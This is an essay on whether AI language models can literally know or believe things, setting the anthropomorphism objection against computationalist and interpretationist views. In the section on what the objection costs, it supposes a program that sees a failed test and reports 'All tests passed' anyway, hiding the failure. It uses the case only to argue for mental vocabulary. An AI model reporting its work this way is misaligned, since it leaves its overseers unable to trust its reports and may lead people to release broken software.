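# Whether machines can be said to know: the anthropomorphism objection and the claim that human cognition can be formalised

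## What the two claims say, and the terms they use

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in terms of states of mind, saying that a system knows something, believes it or is uncertain about it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such descriptions can be literally true. For example, someone might say "The model knows that Paris is in France, but is unsure of the street" about a chatbot that, when asked repeatedly for the address of a small Paris bookshop, always names the right country but gives a different street each time.

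The *anthropomorphism objection* is the claim that words such as "know" and "uncertain" attribute to machines human features they lack. Someone who holds it can grant that the chatbot gets the country right but deny that it has any belief about where Paris is. She would rather describe the output. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with the statement that its output contains the answer. Similarly, "unsure of the street" would become a statement about how much the answers vary between attempts.

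The opposing claim, the *formalisation claim*, is that human knowing and reasoning can be stated in formal or computational terms. If, for a person, knowing where Paris is consists in storing certain information and using it according to some procedure, then a machine that does the same would seem to know it too. Refusing to say that the machine knows, on the grounds that it is not human, would be *anthropocentrism*, which means treating the human way of doing something as the only way that counts.

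These claims can both be true. Someone can consistently think that human thought is computation and that present chatbots carry out the wrong computations. The claims conflict only if we add a premise about how closely the machine resembles a person in the respects that matter, and knowing what the machine does helps us assess that premise.

### How a language model produces an answer

The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and that people use to generate text. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Every unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In the notation that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The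 Philosophy of Language Models*, use, the network computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for the next position given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might receive the highest value.

Software builds a whole answer by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the network again on the longer text. After "Paris is a city in", nearly all the probability may fall on "France". After "The bookshop's address is 14 rue", it may spread over dozens of tokens with a few per cent each, and the pick will then differ from run to run if the software draws at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The chosen street name appears in the text with no more sign of doubt than "France" did, unless training has made a hedge such as "I am not certain" the more likely continuation.

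Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose central component is called "attention". Each token starts as a generic vector, or list of numbers. At every layer, the attention mechanism updates that vector with a weighted combination of information from other tokens, giving larger weights to those more relevant in context. Millière and Buckner's example is "The student chose the class because it was easy". If "class" gets a large weight when the network updates the vector for "it", that vector can carry the information that the pronoun refers to the class.

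The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm runs through a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on selected examples of prompts and good responses, then using people's rankings of responses to adjust it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced systems go through another stage, after which they write a "reasoning trace" before the answer.

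Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts tokens. The inference fails because posttraining optimises the network for things other than prediction, and because a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. A network trained only to predict text may, for instance, become able to translate. Rejecting the inference does not show that machines can know. Researchers have to study a trained network to find out whether it has a given capacity.

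### Knowledge, belief and credence

"Knows that Paris is in France" ascribes *propositional knowledge*, which is knowing that something is so, rather than knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. On the traditional analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows a proposition if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that these conditions are not enough, because a justified belief can be true by luck. For example, a thirsty traveller might see a mirage, believe there is water there, and then happen to find some under a rock at that spot.

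The dispute in the Paris case starts with belief, since the truth of the statement is not in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use the word for the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. Believing something in this sense does not require thinking about it at the time. At any given moment, an adult is not thinking about most of what she believes, so a machine's lack of conscious reflection would not by itself show that it has no beliefs.

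Some philosophers also recognise a "lightweight" sense of knowing that requires true belief but no justification. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer may be however many say "Vienna". A chatbot would pass that test too, but the teacher is assuming that her students believe their answers, and whether a chatbot believes its answers is in dispute. A few philosophers drop the belief requirement as well. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. Because Albert also gets most of the other questions right, Radford concluded that he had learned the date and knew it without believing it. The case is contested, since Albert may believe the date tacitly or may not know it, and it concerns a person who once learned some history, not a machine.

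The other half of the sentence, "unsure of the street", concerns *credence*, a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Outright belief is closer to commitment or being sure. A customer could have a credence of 0.5 that the shop is in one street, 0.3 that it is in a second and 0.2 that it is in a third, without believing outright that it is in any of them. Those figures look much like a language model's output, which is one reason the comparison between people and models comes so easily. But the model assigns its probabilities to tokens rather than to propositions about the shop.

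### What a state does and what it is made of

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Whether it matters that a chatbot has no biological neurons depends partly on whether this view is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simplistic example, in which pain is defined as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity may fill that role. On this definition, if a silicon-based state filled it in a hypothetical Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers say that different materials can *realise* the same state.

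On this view, the belief that Paris is in France is a state defined by what causes it and what it leads to. Maps and teachers can cause it. Together with a wish to see Paris, it leads to buying a ticket to France, and together with the belief that France is in Europe, it leads to the belief that Paris is in Europe too. Being made of silicon would not prevent a machine from having such a state. A functionalist could still decline to say that a chatbot "believes" anything, on the ground that it has no wishes or perceptions for the state to connect with.

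*Computationalism* is the view that the states and processes of the mind are computational. Its classical version models the mind on the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a finite table of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the claim is that a suitable abstract description of this general kind is literally true of core mental processes such as reasoning and decision-making, and that neurons, silicon chips or even pulleys and levers could carry out what it describes. Computationalism and functionalism are often held together, but they are separate doctrines. Jerry Fodor, one of computationalism's chief defenders, pointed out that computationalism concerns how mental processes work, while functionalism concerns what makes something a mental state.

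### Three strengths of the formalisation claim

"Human knowing can be formalised" can mean several things, and evidence for a modest version does not carry over to a bold one.

The weakest form of the claim is that the norms of rational belief can be stated formally. Bayesian epistemology is the standard example. It uses the laws of probability as constraints on rational credences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, adds a rule for changing them in the light of evidence. After learning E, the new credence in a hypothesis H should be the old value of P(H and E) divided by the old value of P(E). If the customer with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 learns that the shop is not in the first street, she should divide the other two figures by 0.5, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. This is a standard for how she ought to reason, which she may fail to meet, and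 it does not describe what goes on in her head. It also does not specify who or what has credences, so it cannot show that a language model has any.

An intermediate version holds that researchers can model human thinking computationally, by writing a program whose steps or results match those of people. This claim concerns what a scientific method can achieve, so someone can accept it while denying that thought is computation, just as meteorologists can simulate storms without holding that storms are computations. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* distinguishes such modelling from computationalism proper for this reason.

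The strongest version of the formalisation claim is that human thinking *is* computation. Part of its appeal comes from work on formalising mathematics. Mathematicians such as David Hilbert showed that a good deal of mathematical reasoning can proceed by rules that refer only to the shapes of symbols and never to their meanings, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a machine can follow any rules of that sort. A machine can therefore reproduce any reasoning that has been formalised in this way, but people disagree about whether it is then doing what a person does. Turing seems to have thought that a machine working through an addition does the same thing as a person working through it. Others reply that the person is aware that the symbols stand for numbers, that this awareness is part of what she is doing, and that the machine only simulates the rest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's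 *Computational Theory of Mind* ranks the theory among the most influential and most contentious approaches to the mind.

Only the strongest version is a claim about what human thinking is, so only that version supports a direct inference from people to machines. Even then, computing alone does not seem to be enough, since a pocket calculator computes and few people would say it has beliefs. One would still have to show that a language model performs the relevant computations.

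### How the two vocabularies crossed

Both sides use a vocabulary that already mixed minds and machines long before chatbots existed. Floridi and Nobre (2024) explain in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* that a new science has more phenomena to describe than words for them, so it borrows terms from neighbouring fields, and those terms keep some of their old associations. AI took many of its terms from the study of minds and brains. Arthur Samuel coined, or at least popularised, "machine learning" in 1959. "Hallucination", which in psychology means a perceptual experience without an external stimulus, became the word for output that departs from the facts or from the input. The name "artificial intelligence" began partly as a way to raise money. John McCarthy recalled in 1973 that he invented it to get funding for a summer study in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried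 "complex information processing", but it did not catch on.

Meanwhile, psychology and neuroscience were borrowing from computing and information theory. Psychologists began to speak of *encoding*, storing and retrieving information, and of mental *processing*. Ulric Neisser, in the 1967 book that helped found cognitive psychology, compared the psychologist's task to working out how a computer has been programmed. Freire and colleagues call this second tendency "mechanomorphism", the attribution of machine-like properties to things that are not machines. They suspect that the first tendency encourages it.

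"Attention" is Floridi and Nobre's main example. In psychology, attention covers the processes that prioritise some neural or psychological signals over others, according to what matters for guiding behaviour at the moment. A person at a party, for example, attends to one voice and loses the rest. In a transformer, attention is the calculation of weights described above, with no behaviour to guide or awareness to concentrate. Floridi and Nobre consider the resemblance superficial and negligible. That seems too dismissive, because both kinds of attention select what is relevant in a context, which is presumably why the word appealed to engineers. Their warning that the word suggests much more than the calculation contains is more convincing, and it resembles Drew McDermott's earlier warning about programs with routines called UNDERSTAND.

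Floridi and Nobre object to AI and brain science borrowing each other's terms. In their view, it has led AI researchers to talk about unintelligent machines as if they had minds, and brain scientists to reduce minds to calculating devices. A computationalist would answer that the brain scientists' borrowing reflects a discovery about the mind. The history does not settle which of them is right, and it is more complicated than an exchange between two fields. Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as "reckoning" in 1651, three centuries before cognitive psychology. In Turing's 1936 paper, "computer" refers only to people who carry out calculations by rote, so the language psychologists later borrowed from computing had partly begun as a description of human work.

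Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the language by decree. They hope instead that meanings will shift as knowledge improves. People still say that the sun rises, though almost nobody thinks that it moves around the Earth. James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to customers who used horses, so he measured what a mine horse could do and defined one horsepower as 550 foot-pounds of work per second. People still use the unit without thinking that engines are like horses. Floridi and Nobre suggest that people may one day treat the vocabulary of AI the same way.

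The analogy with horsepower fits some words better than others. The word "horsepower" stopped implying a horse because Watt gave it a definition that anyone could check without one. "Attention" in a transformer is also defined by a formula, so an engineer can use the word for years without thinking of minds. "Know" has no agreed definition of this kind for machines, so people who apply it to a chatbot rely mostly on what it means when they apply it to each other.

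## The objection that words such as "know" project a human mind onto machines

People who object to saying that a machine "knows" something often combine two separate arguments. The first is that when we say a person knows something, we expect her to know and do other things too, and using the same word for a machine encourages those expectations before anyone has checked them. The second is that machines lack something that knowing requires, such as goals, contact with the world or the ability to give reasons. Good test results could satisfy someone who worries about unchecked expectations, but they would not persuade someone who thinks that only living agents can know anything.

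### The conclusions that a word brings with it

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the argument about inference long before language models existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes her program does. If she calls its main loop UNDERSTAND, she has assumed what she ought to show, and she may mislead many people, including herself. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether she could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) records that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has since listed the habit among the fallacies in thinking about AI.

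The test needs a small change for language models. McDermott's programmer wrote the loop and chose its name, but nobody writes a routine called KNOW into a language model. People use the word to describe what the trained network does, and we can still replace it with a neutral label. Suppose a chatbot answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and we say that it is in state K17 instead of saying that it knows this. We can then find out what K17 involves by asking the question in French, asking which country lies north of Burundi, or insisting that the right answer is Uganda to see whether the chatbot gives way. The word "knows" would have led us to expect success at all of these, so any failure shows where the word would have misled us.

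The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a similar complaint about the name of the whole field. She argues that calling protein folding, chess, translation and chat "artificial intelligence" creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when these are separate, purpose-built systems. That seems right about protein folding but is less convincing about translation and chat, since the same chatbot can do both.

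Murray Shanahan, who works on AI at Imperial College London, applies this kind of caution to "know" and "believe". In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he imagines giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and getting back "Neil Armstrong". In his view, we are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public body of English text, not who first walked on the Moon. Similarly, "Twinkle, twinkle" gets the response "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring gets "the Shire". For a human reader, Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world and Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, while the nursery rhyme hardly states a fact at all. Shanahan claims that these distinctions are invisible at the level of what the model itself does, which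 is to generate likely words in every case.

Shanahan concludes that it is a mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. Someone can likewise know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a statement that anyone could know to be true. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia *knew* where Burundi was would be a figure of speech.

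The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show which side a given model falls on. A network might predict "Burundi" because it stores and uses information about where countries are. Shanahan writes that the model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. That is a strong claim about unexamined mechanisms, and it comes close to the redescription fallacy. His paraphrase also has to change as training changes. He accepts that once developers have trained a model on people's preferences, we are asking which likely words users and raters would most approve of. Developers also reward some models for solving mathematics and programming problems correctly. An accurate paraphrase for those models would have to mention correctness, so truth would no longer be something that only the reader brings to the exchange.

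In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he never meant to claim that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be if a person said the same thing.

Read this way, the argument about inference puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the word, but it doesn't show that they can't meet it. The argument also applies to words that make machines sound simpler than people. Calling a chatbot "autocomplete" suggests that it will fail at everything a phone's autocomplete would, and nobody has established that either. Shanahan himself warns that human-like descriptions can make users underestimate a system as well as overestimate it, because they may expect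 only human-level performance on tasks where the system does better than people.

### Whether a tool can know anything

Some philosophers think that no test could show that a language model knows something, because it is the wrong kind of thing to know anything. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue this in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), a short reply to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which consists in reliable success at tasks such as generating the next word.

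Goddu and colleagues think that language models have more in common with maps and abacuses than with the people who design and use them. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They aren't ignorant either, since only something that could have known can be ignorant. The map has no destination to reach, and the abacus has no debts to pay. People need knowledge to make a map and to use one, but the map itself has none.

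Comparing chatbots to maps does not prove much by itself. A map does nothing until someone reads it, whereas a chatbot can propose a route, explain it and change it when the user mentions a closed road. Anyone who thinks these abilities amount to knowledge will say that maps know nothing because maps lack these abilities. So Goddu and colleagues need a reason to think that these abilities do not matter.

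Goddu and colleagues give the example of lights on a wall that repeat in the order green, yellow, red. You can predict that green comes after red without understanding what produces the sequence or what would change it. For that you would have to know, for instance, that the colours come from a traffic light outside. According to Goddu and colleagues, evidence from developmental psychology suggests that people acquire the idea of a cause from their own and others' goal-directed actions. A baby who shakes a rattle, for example, is finding out what her shaking does. They argue that no amount of prediction from observations could supply the notion of *making* something happen. They add that "instrumental knowledge" is a poor name for predictive success, because psychologists normally use the term for what people and animals learn about the connection between their own actions and the results.

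Goddu and colleagues are right that watching often fails to settle what causes what. The lights would look the same whether each lamp triggered the next or a timer ran all three, and you might have to break a lamp to find out. But the text used to train language models differs from a bare sequence of lights because it includes repair manuals, reports of medical trials and many other accounts of what happened when people interfered with things. Someone who has never touched a traffic light can learn from a manual that a timer runs it. Goddu and colleagues could reply that she understands the manual only because she has acted on other things in her life. That may be true, but it is a further claim about what it takes to learn from other people's reports, and the example of the lights does not support it.

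Yildirim and Paul conceded that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models could acquire causal knowledge of the world, and Goddu and colleagues think it takes three such leaps.

- **A model could become the thing it models.** Goddu and colleagues call this absurd, and for some things it is. A simulated storm makes nothing wet. But a program that accurately models someone doing sums also gets the sums right. Whether knowing is more like raining or more like adding is a large part of what the two sides disagree about, so it needs an argument.
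- **Detecting patterns and generating tokens could be a way of acquiring causal knowledge.** Goddu and colleagues reply that something can link "empty tokens" in ways that we recognise as true to physics or arithmetic without itself knowing any physics or arithmetic. Their support for this is the example of the lights, with the limits already described.
- **Language models are agents.** In their view, models perform our tasks and have none of their own. It would be better to say that they "do not really do anything at all".

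The letter's objection depends mainly on denying that language models have agency. The argument is that only agents with tasks of their own can know anything, and language models have no such tasks, so they do not know anything. This is valid, but the letter does little to defend the first premise. A person who is completely paralysed still knows her own name, so knowing can't depend on being able to act at the moment. An accountant can spend all day on other people's tasks and still know a great deal about tax.

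Goddu and colleagues could say that both of these people still have ends of their own. The accountant does her clients' returns because she wants the fee, or likes the work. Accounting software has no comparable end. This seems to me the best reading of the premise, and it explains why they say that a model's answers are truth-preserving and relevant only by our standards. If nothing counts as success or failure *for the system*, then perhaps it cannot get anything right or wrong.

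They also assume that everything is either a tool or an agent. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, although people set those goals and the conditions it works under. The category seems to fit a program that spends an afternoon fixing a software fault. It is a stretch to say that such a program does nothing, though it may have no ends of its own.

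### Giving reasons and meaning what one says

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars set a different requirement. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that to call a state one of knowing is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", rather than to give an empirical description of it. On this view, to say that someone knows the shop is shut is to credit her with a claim she can justify, and a complete account of her brain would not by itself do that.

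Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, illustrates the point with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is as reliable as any person, but it does not treat "red" as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". Brandom concludes that it no more applies the concept of red than iron applies the concept of wetness by rusting in the rain.

Chatbots do much better than the parrot. They say that red things are coloured and that nothing is red and green all over, and they give reasons when asked. If the requirement were only to produce the right inferences, they would meet much of it. Someone who accepts Sellars's view can answer that giving a reason also means standing by it. If I say that the shop is shut because it is Sunday, and you point out that it is Monday, I have to take back my claim or find another reason. If I do neither, you can hold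 it against me tomorrow. A chatbot can be held to its claims in this way only if it has a record of earlier conversations, and even then only up to a point. It is unclear how much more Sellars's view requires, because being answerable for a claim depends partly on whether other people treat you as answerable.

The parrot at least has contact with red things, but Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text has no such contact with what its words refer to. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two people, A and B, alone on separate islands, who exchange written messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts in and impersonates B. For a while A notices nothing. One day she writes that an angry bear is attacking her, that she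 has some sticks, and that she needs advice. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system cannot learn this relation from the form of the messages alone. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* explains their reasoning that people rely on a great deal outside language to work out what someone means, and that a system cannot get any of this from the text unless it has already mastered the language.

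The story now looks wrong as a prediction about performance. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, presumably because many people have written about them. But Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They say that the obstacle to learning meaning from form is *a priori*, so it should also hold for an octopus whose advice saves A's life. I think many people would feel much less sure that this octopus understood nothing, which suggests that the original octopus's failure was part of what made the story persuasive.

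Freire and colleagues point out that the argument also assumes that meaning involves a relation to something outside language. *Distributional* theories hold instead that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which a system can learn from text. *Conceptual role* theories hold that meaning consists in the part a concept plays in inference. For example, classifying something as a dog supports the conclusion that it is an animal. Freire and colleagues doubt that language models process concepts in this way.

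Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. Their argument does not assume that meaning requires contact with the things one talks about. Suppose that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". They argue that her intention settles whether "bat" means a flying animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she means the animal, but the thing in the window is plainly a cricket bat and everyone takes her to be talking about that. They think most people would still say that what she said was false, so the listeners' interpretation does not fix the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and finally to all language, since any string of sounds could have belonged to another language with a different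 meaning. They nevertheless accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from reading the outputs of language models.

An opponent will dispute the claim that models lack intentions. If a chatbot has been discussing caves and nocturnal animals, something in the network makes it keep using "bat" to mean the animal, and anyone who denies that models have intentions would have to explain why this falls short of one. Even if the outputs were meaningless, it wouldn't follow that the system knows nothing. A dog's barks do not express propositions, but most people would say that the dog knows where its food is.

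### Seven differences between human and machine judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) present a more recent version of the objection in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They break human judgement into stages and argue that language models lack what people have at each stage. They describe a model's answer as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links are learned probabilities, so that a "conclusion" is just the place where the walk stops. They infer that language models do not form beliefs.

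Describing a language model as a random walk from word to word doesn't show that it has no beliefs. The description leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model calculates the probabilities at each step from all the preceding text. We could also describe someone typing an email as a random process that moves from word to word, with probabilities that depend on what she has written so far, and she would still have beliefs even if that description were accurate.

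The stages are more informative. The table lists the seven differences and what seems to change when a system can use tools, such as a web browser, a camera or a program that runs code.

| Difference | People | Language models, on this account | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text | Partly closes: the system can receive images and measurements |
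| Parsing | Perceive a situation with objects and people in it | Split a string into tokens | No change |
| Experience | Draw on memories of events, and on an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | Draw on statistical associations between words | Partly closes: the system can consult a log of past events |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no goals of their own | No change |
| Causality | Use causal models | Use correlations | Partly closes: the system can change something and observe the result |
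| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output | Partly closes: the system can check an answer before giving it |
| Value | Have something at stake | Have nothing at stake | No change |

The difference in parsing looks weaker than the rest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare all of human perception with tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens, and give the example of "therapist" splitting into "the rapist". But tokenisation only prepares the text, and any interpreting the network does may happen in the layers that follow. A fairer human counterpart to tokenisation might be the retina, which does not understand situations either.

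Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim about metacognition is also too strong. A language model always produces some token, but that token can begin the sentence "I don't know", and a person who says "I don't know" has produced an output too. They say that when a model writes such a sentence, no internal signal of confidence lies behind it. Researchers have to examine particular networks to find out whether that is true.

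Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that search, memory and other tools only partly mitigate the problem, and may lower the error rate while making the output more persuasive. They are especially worried about a condition they call *Epistemia*, in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that a user feels she knows the answer without having judged it. They say this can happen even when the answers are accurate, which seems right, since a student who copies correct answers has not worked them out.

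But this worry is about the user, and it leaves open what the system is doing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that human judgement belongs to a loop in which people test their claims against the world and revise them. A system that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and corrects its mistake is in such a loop, at least for the code. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also recommend testing whether systems abstain when they should, and whether their conclusions hold up when someone intervenes on the causes. If a system passed those tests, they would have to say what it still lacked.

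Shanahan thinks that talk of belief becomes gradually more appropriate as a system gains tools, vision and a body. He regards the original setting for the word "belief" as one in which someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, looks, and adjusts what she says. A simple chatbot can't do this, but a system with access to a computer's files can do something close to it if the question is whether a file is empty. By Shanahan's standard, then, we would need fewer caveats to say that such a system has beliefs about the file than about the pot.

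He does not think adding a camera or a body is enough. If a model that takes images says "This is a picture of a dog", it may be responding to a kennel, since kennels often appear alongside dogs. He also discusses SayCan, a system in which a language model suggests actions for a robot, such as finding a sponge, while a separate component uses the robot's sensors to determine which actions are possible. The robot acts in the real world, but its language model learned from text alone, and it uses language for far fewer purposes than a person does.

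The premises about mere prediction and lack of contact with the world hold up well for a network that only continues text, but much less well for systems that act and observe the results. Tool use does little to weaken the premises about motivation and value, because access to a browser does not give a system anything to care about. The case that tool-using systems know nothing therefore rests mostly on Goddu and colleagues' claim about having tasks of one's own.

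### What the objection costs

Someone who stops saying that machines "know" things still has to explain what they do, and the replacements can be too clumsy for sustained conversation. Shanahan gives the example of telling a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of. His alternative is to say that ChatGPT's weights "predispose it to emit the string XYZ when prompted with the string ABC".

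Clumsier wording is acceptable if it conveys the same distinctions, but this is harder to achieve when describing errors and concealment. Imagine two programs that each report "All tests passed" when one of the tests has failed. The first never ran the tests. The second ran them, received a message about the failure, and reported success anyway. We would naturally say that the first did not know about the failure and that the second knew and hid it. The difference matters because the first program needs to run its tests, while someone has to find out why the second one's reports depart from its results. We can't draw this distinction by describing only what the outputs contain, since they are the same. "Encodes" does not help much either, because an encyclopedia encodes facts that never affect anything it does, whereas we want to say that the information about the failure was available to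 the second program and affected other things it did.

An objector can say that the second program received the message, that the message affected which file it edited next, and that its report left out the failure. This description is accurate and does not mention a mind. But it identifies a state of the program by its causes and effects, which is how a functionalist defines a belief. The better the description explains what the program did, the more the objector needs to say what "know" would add.

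She might instead describe the chatbot as playing a role, as Shanahan and two co-authors proposed in 2023. The second program would then be playing an assistant that covers up a failure. This avoids attributing a mind to the program, much as we can describe Iago's lies without accusing the actor of lying. However, an actor playing Iago does not ruin a real marriage, whereas the program's false report may lead someone to release broken software. We would still want to know what in the program produced the report.

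The objector's other problem is that infants and animals know things too. Goddu and colleagues can accept this because they base knowledge of the world on goal-directed action. In their sense, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food has knowledge, as does the baby with the rattle. Sellars's requirement is harder to reconcile with infant and animal knowledge, because neither the rat nor the baby can justify anything. Someone who insists on it has to say either that they know nothing or that "know" has a weaker sense when applied to them. If she chooses the weaker sense, she needs a reason not to apply it to machines as well.

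A test based on goal-directed action alone would count animals as knowers, but it would make machines hard to exclude. Developers can train a system by letting it act and strengthening whatever leads to reward, which at least resembles how the rat learned to press the lever. Goddu and colleagues would presumably say that the rat is hungry and the system is not. They write of the differences that we need and want to make "in our lives as social, biological organisms". Requiring biological needs would admit infants and rats and exclude every present machine. But the objector would then have to explain what hunger contributes to *knowing* that the lever brings food, as opposed to wanting the food. Otherwise, her opponents will say that she chose the requirement because it gives the answer she wanted, and she will find it hard to rebut the charge of anthropocentrism.

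## The case for saying literally that a machine knows

Someone who accuses the objectors of anthropocentrism still has to explain what makes it true that a machine knows something. Some philosophers think a machine knows something if treating it as a knower explains what it does. Others also require it to have the right kind of internal states.

### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979) gave two conditions for ascribing beliefs, knowledge or wants to a machine in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. Such an ascription is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict its behaviour or repair it. One of his examples is a customer who complains that a booking program knows she wants a reservation to Boston and can give her one, but won't.

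McCarthy accepted that an engineer with a complete listing of the program could predict its behaviour by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs. But she can't learn its current state from the listing alone, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. "It believes the flight is full" may be the best summary of what she knows about the program's state. This description can also help her fix the program, because she can first identify the false belief about the flight and then look for the faulty record. McCarthy thought such descriptions most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely. Language models seem to qualify, since their developers have all the weights but cannot tell what a model will do just by inspecting them.

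He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, rather than asking whether a machine has a mind. A machine could have beliefs without having beliefs about its own beliefs, and without loving or hating anything. He refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". The argument of Goddu and colleagues has roughly this form, where X is having tasks of its own.

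McCarthy thought that even thermostats have beliefs. By Searle's account, when the philosopher John Searle asked him which ones, McCarthy named three: that it is too hot in here, that it is too cold, and that it is just right (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats must be wrong. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he claimed that any mechanism able to produce mental states about the world needs causal powers equal to the brain's, and that running a program cannot supply them.

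McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he was not ascribing beliefs to every telephone and light switch, and that ascribing them is useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. She learns how the thermostat works by using concepts she already has. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) conceded that nobody needs to ascribe thoughts to a thermostat to understand it. He wanted to include the thermostat for the same reason mathematicians include 0 and 1 among the numbers, although nobody needs a number system to count nothing or a single thing.

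McCarthy's first condition seems to be a stronger reason than Searle's objection to doubt that a thermostat has beliefs. If someone tells us that her grandmother thinks the room is too hot, we expect the grandmother to take off her cardigan or open a window, and to change her mind when she sees the candle. The thermostat will only turn off the furnace. Saying that the thermostat thinks the room is too hot therefore gives us much less information than saying the same of the grandmother, even if the description is useful to a child. A chatbot meets many more of our expectations, so someone could reject McCarthy's claim about thermostats and accept a similar claim about chatbots.

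### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar view in the 1970s by considering how we predict the moves of a chess computer. We could take the *physical stance* and calculate what its circuits will do, which is hopeless in practice. We could take the *design stance*, assume that the program works as designed, and follow its rules step by step. With a good program, most of us would instead assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then look for its best move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

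A critic can agree that this works and still say that the computer only behaves *as if* it had beliefs. Dennett answered that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this kind of view *interpretationism*. It can treat beliefs as real. Buying a train ticket at a counter and buying one online have little in common physically, but we expect either from someone who wants to go to France and believes the train goes there. Someone who predicted only the movements of particles would miss that pattern, and Dennett thought such patterns were real.

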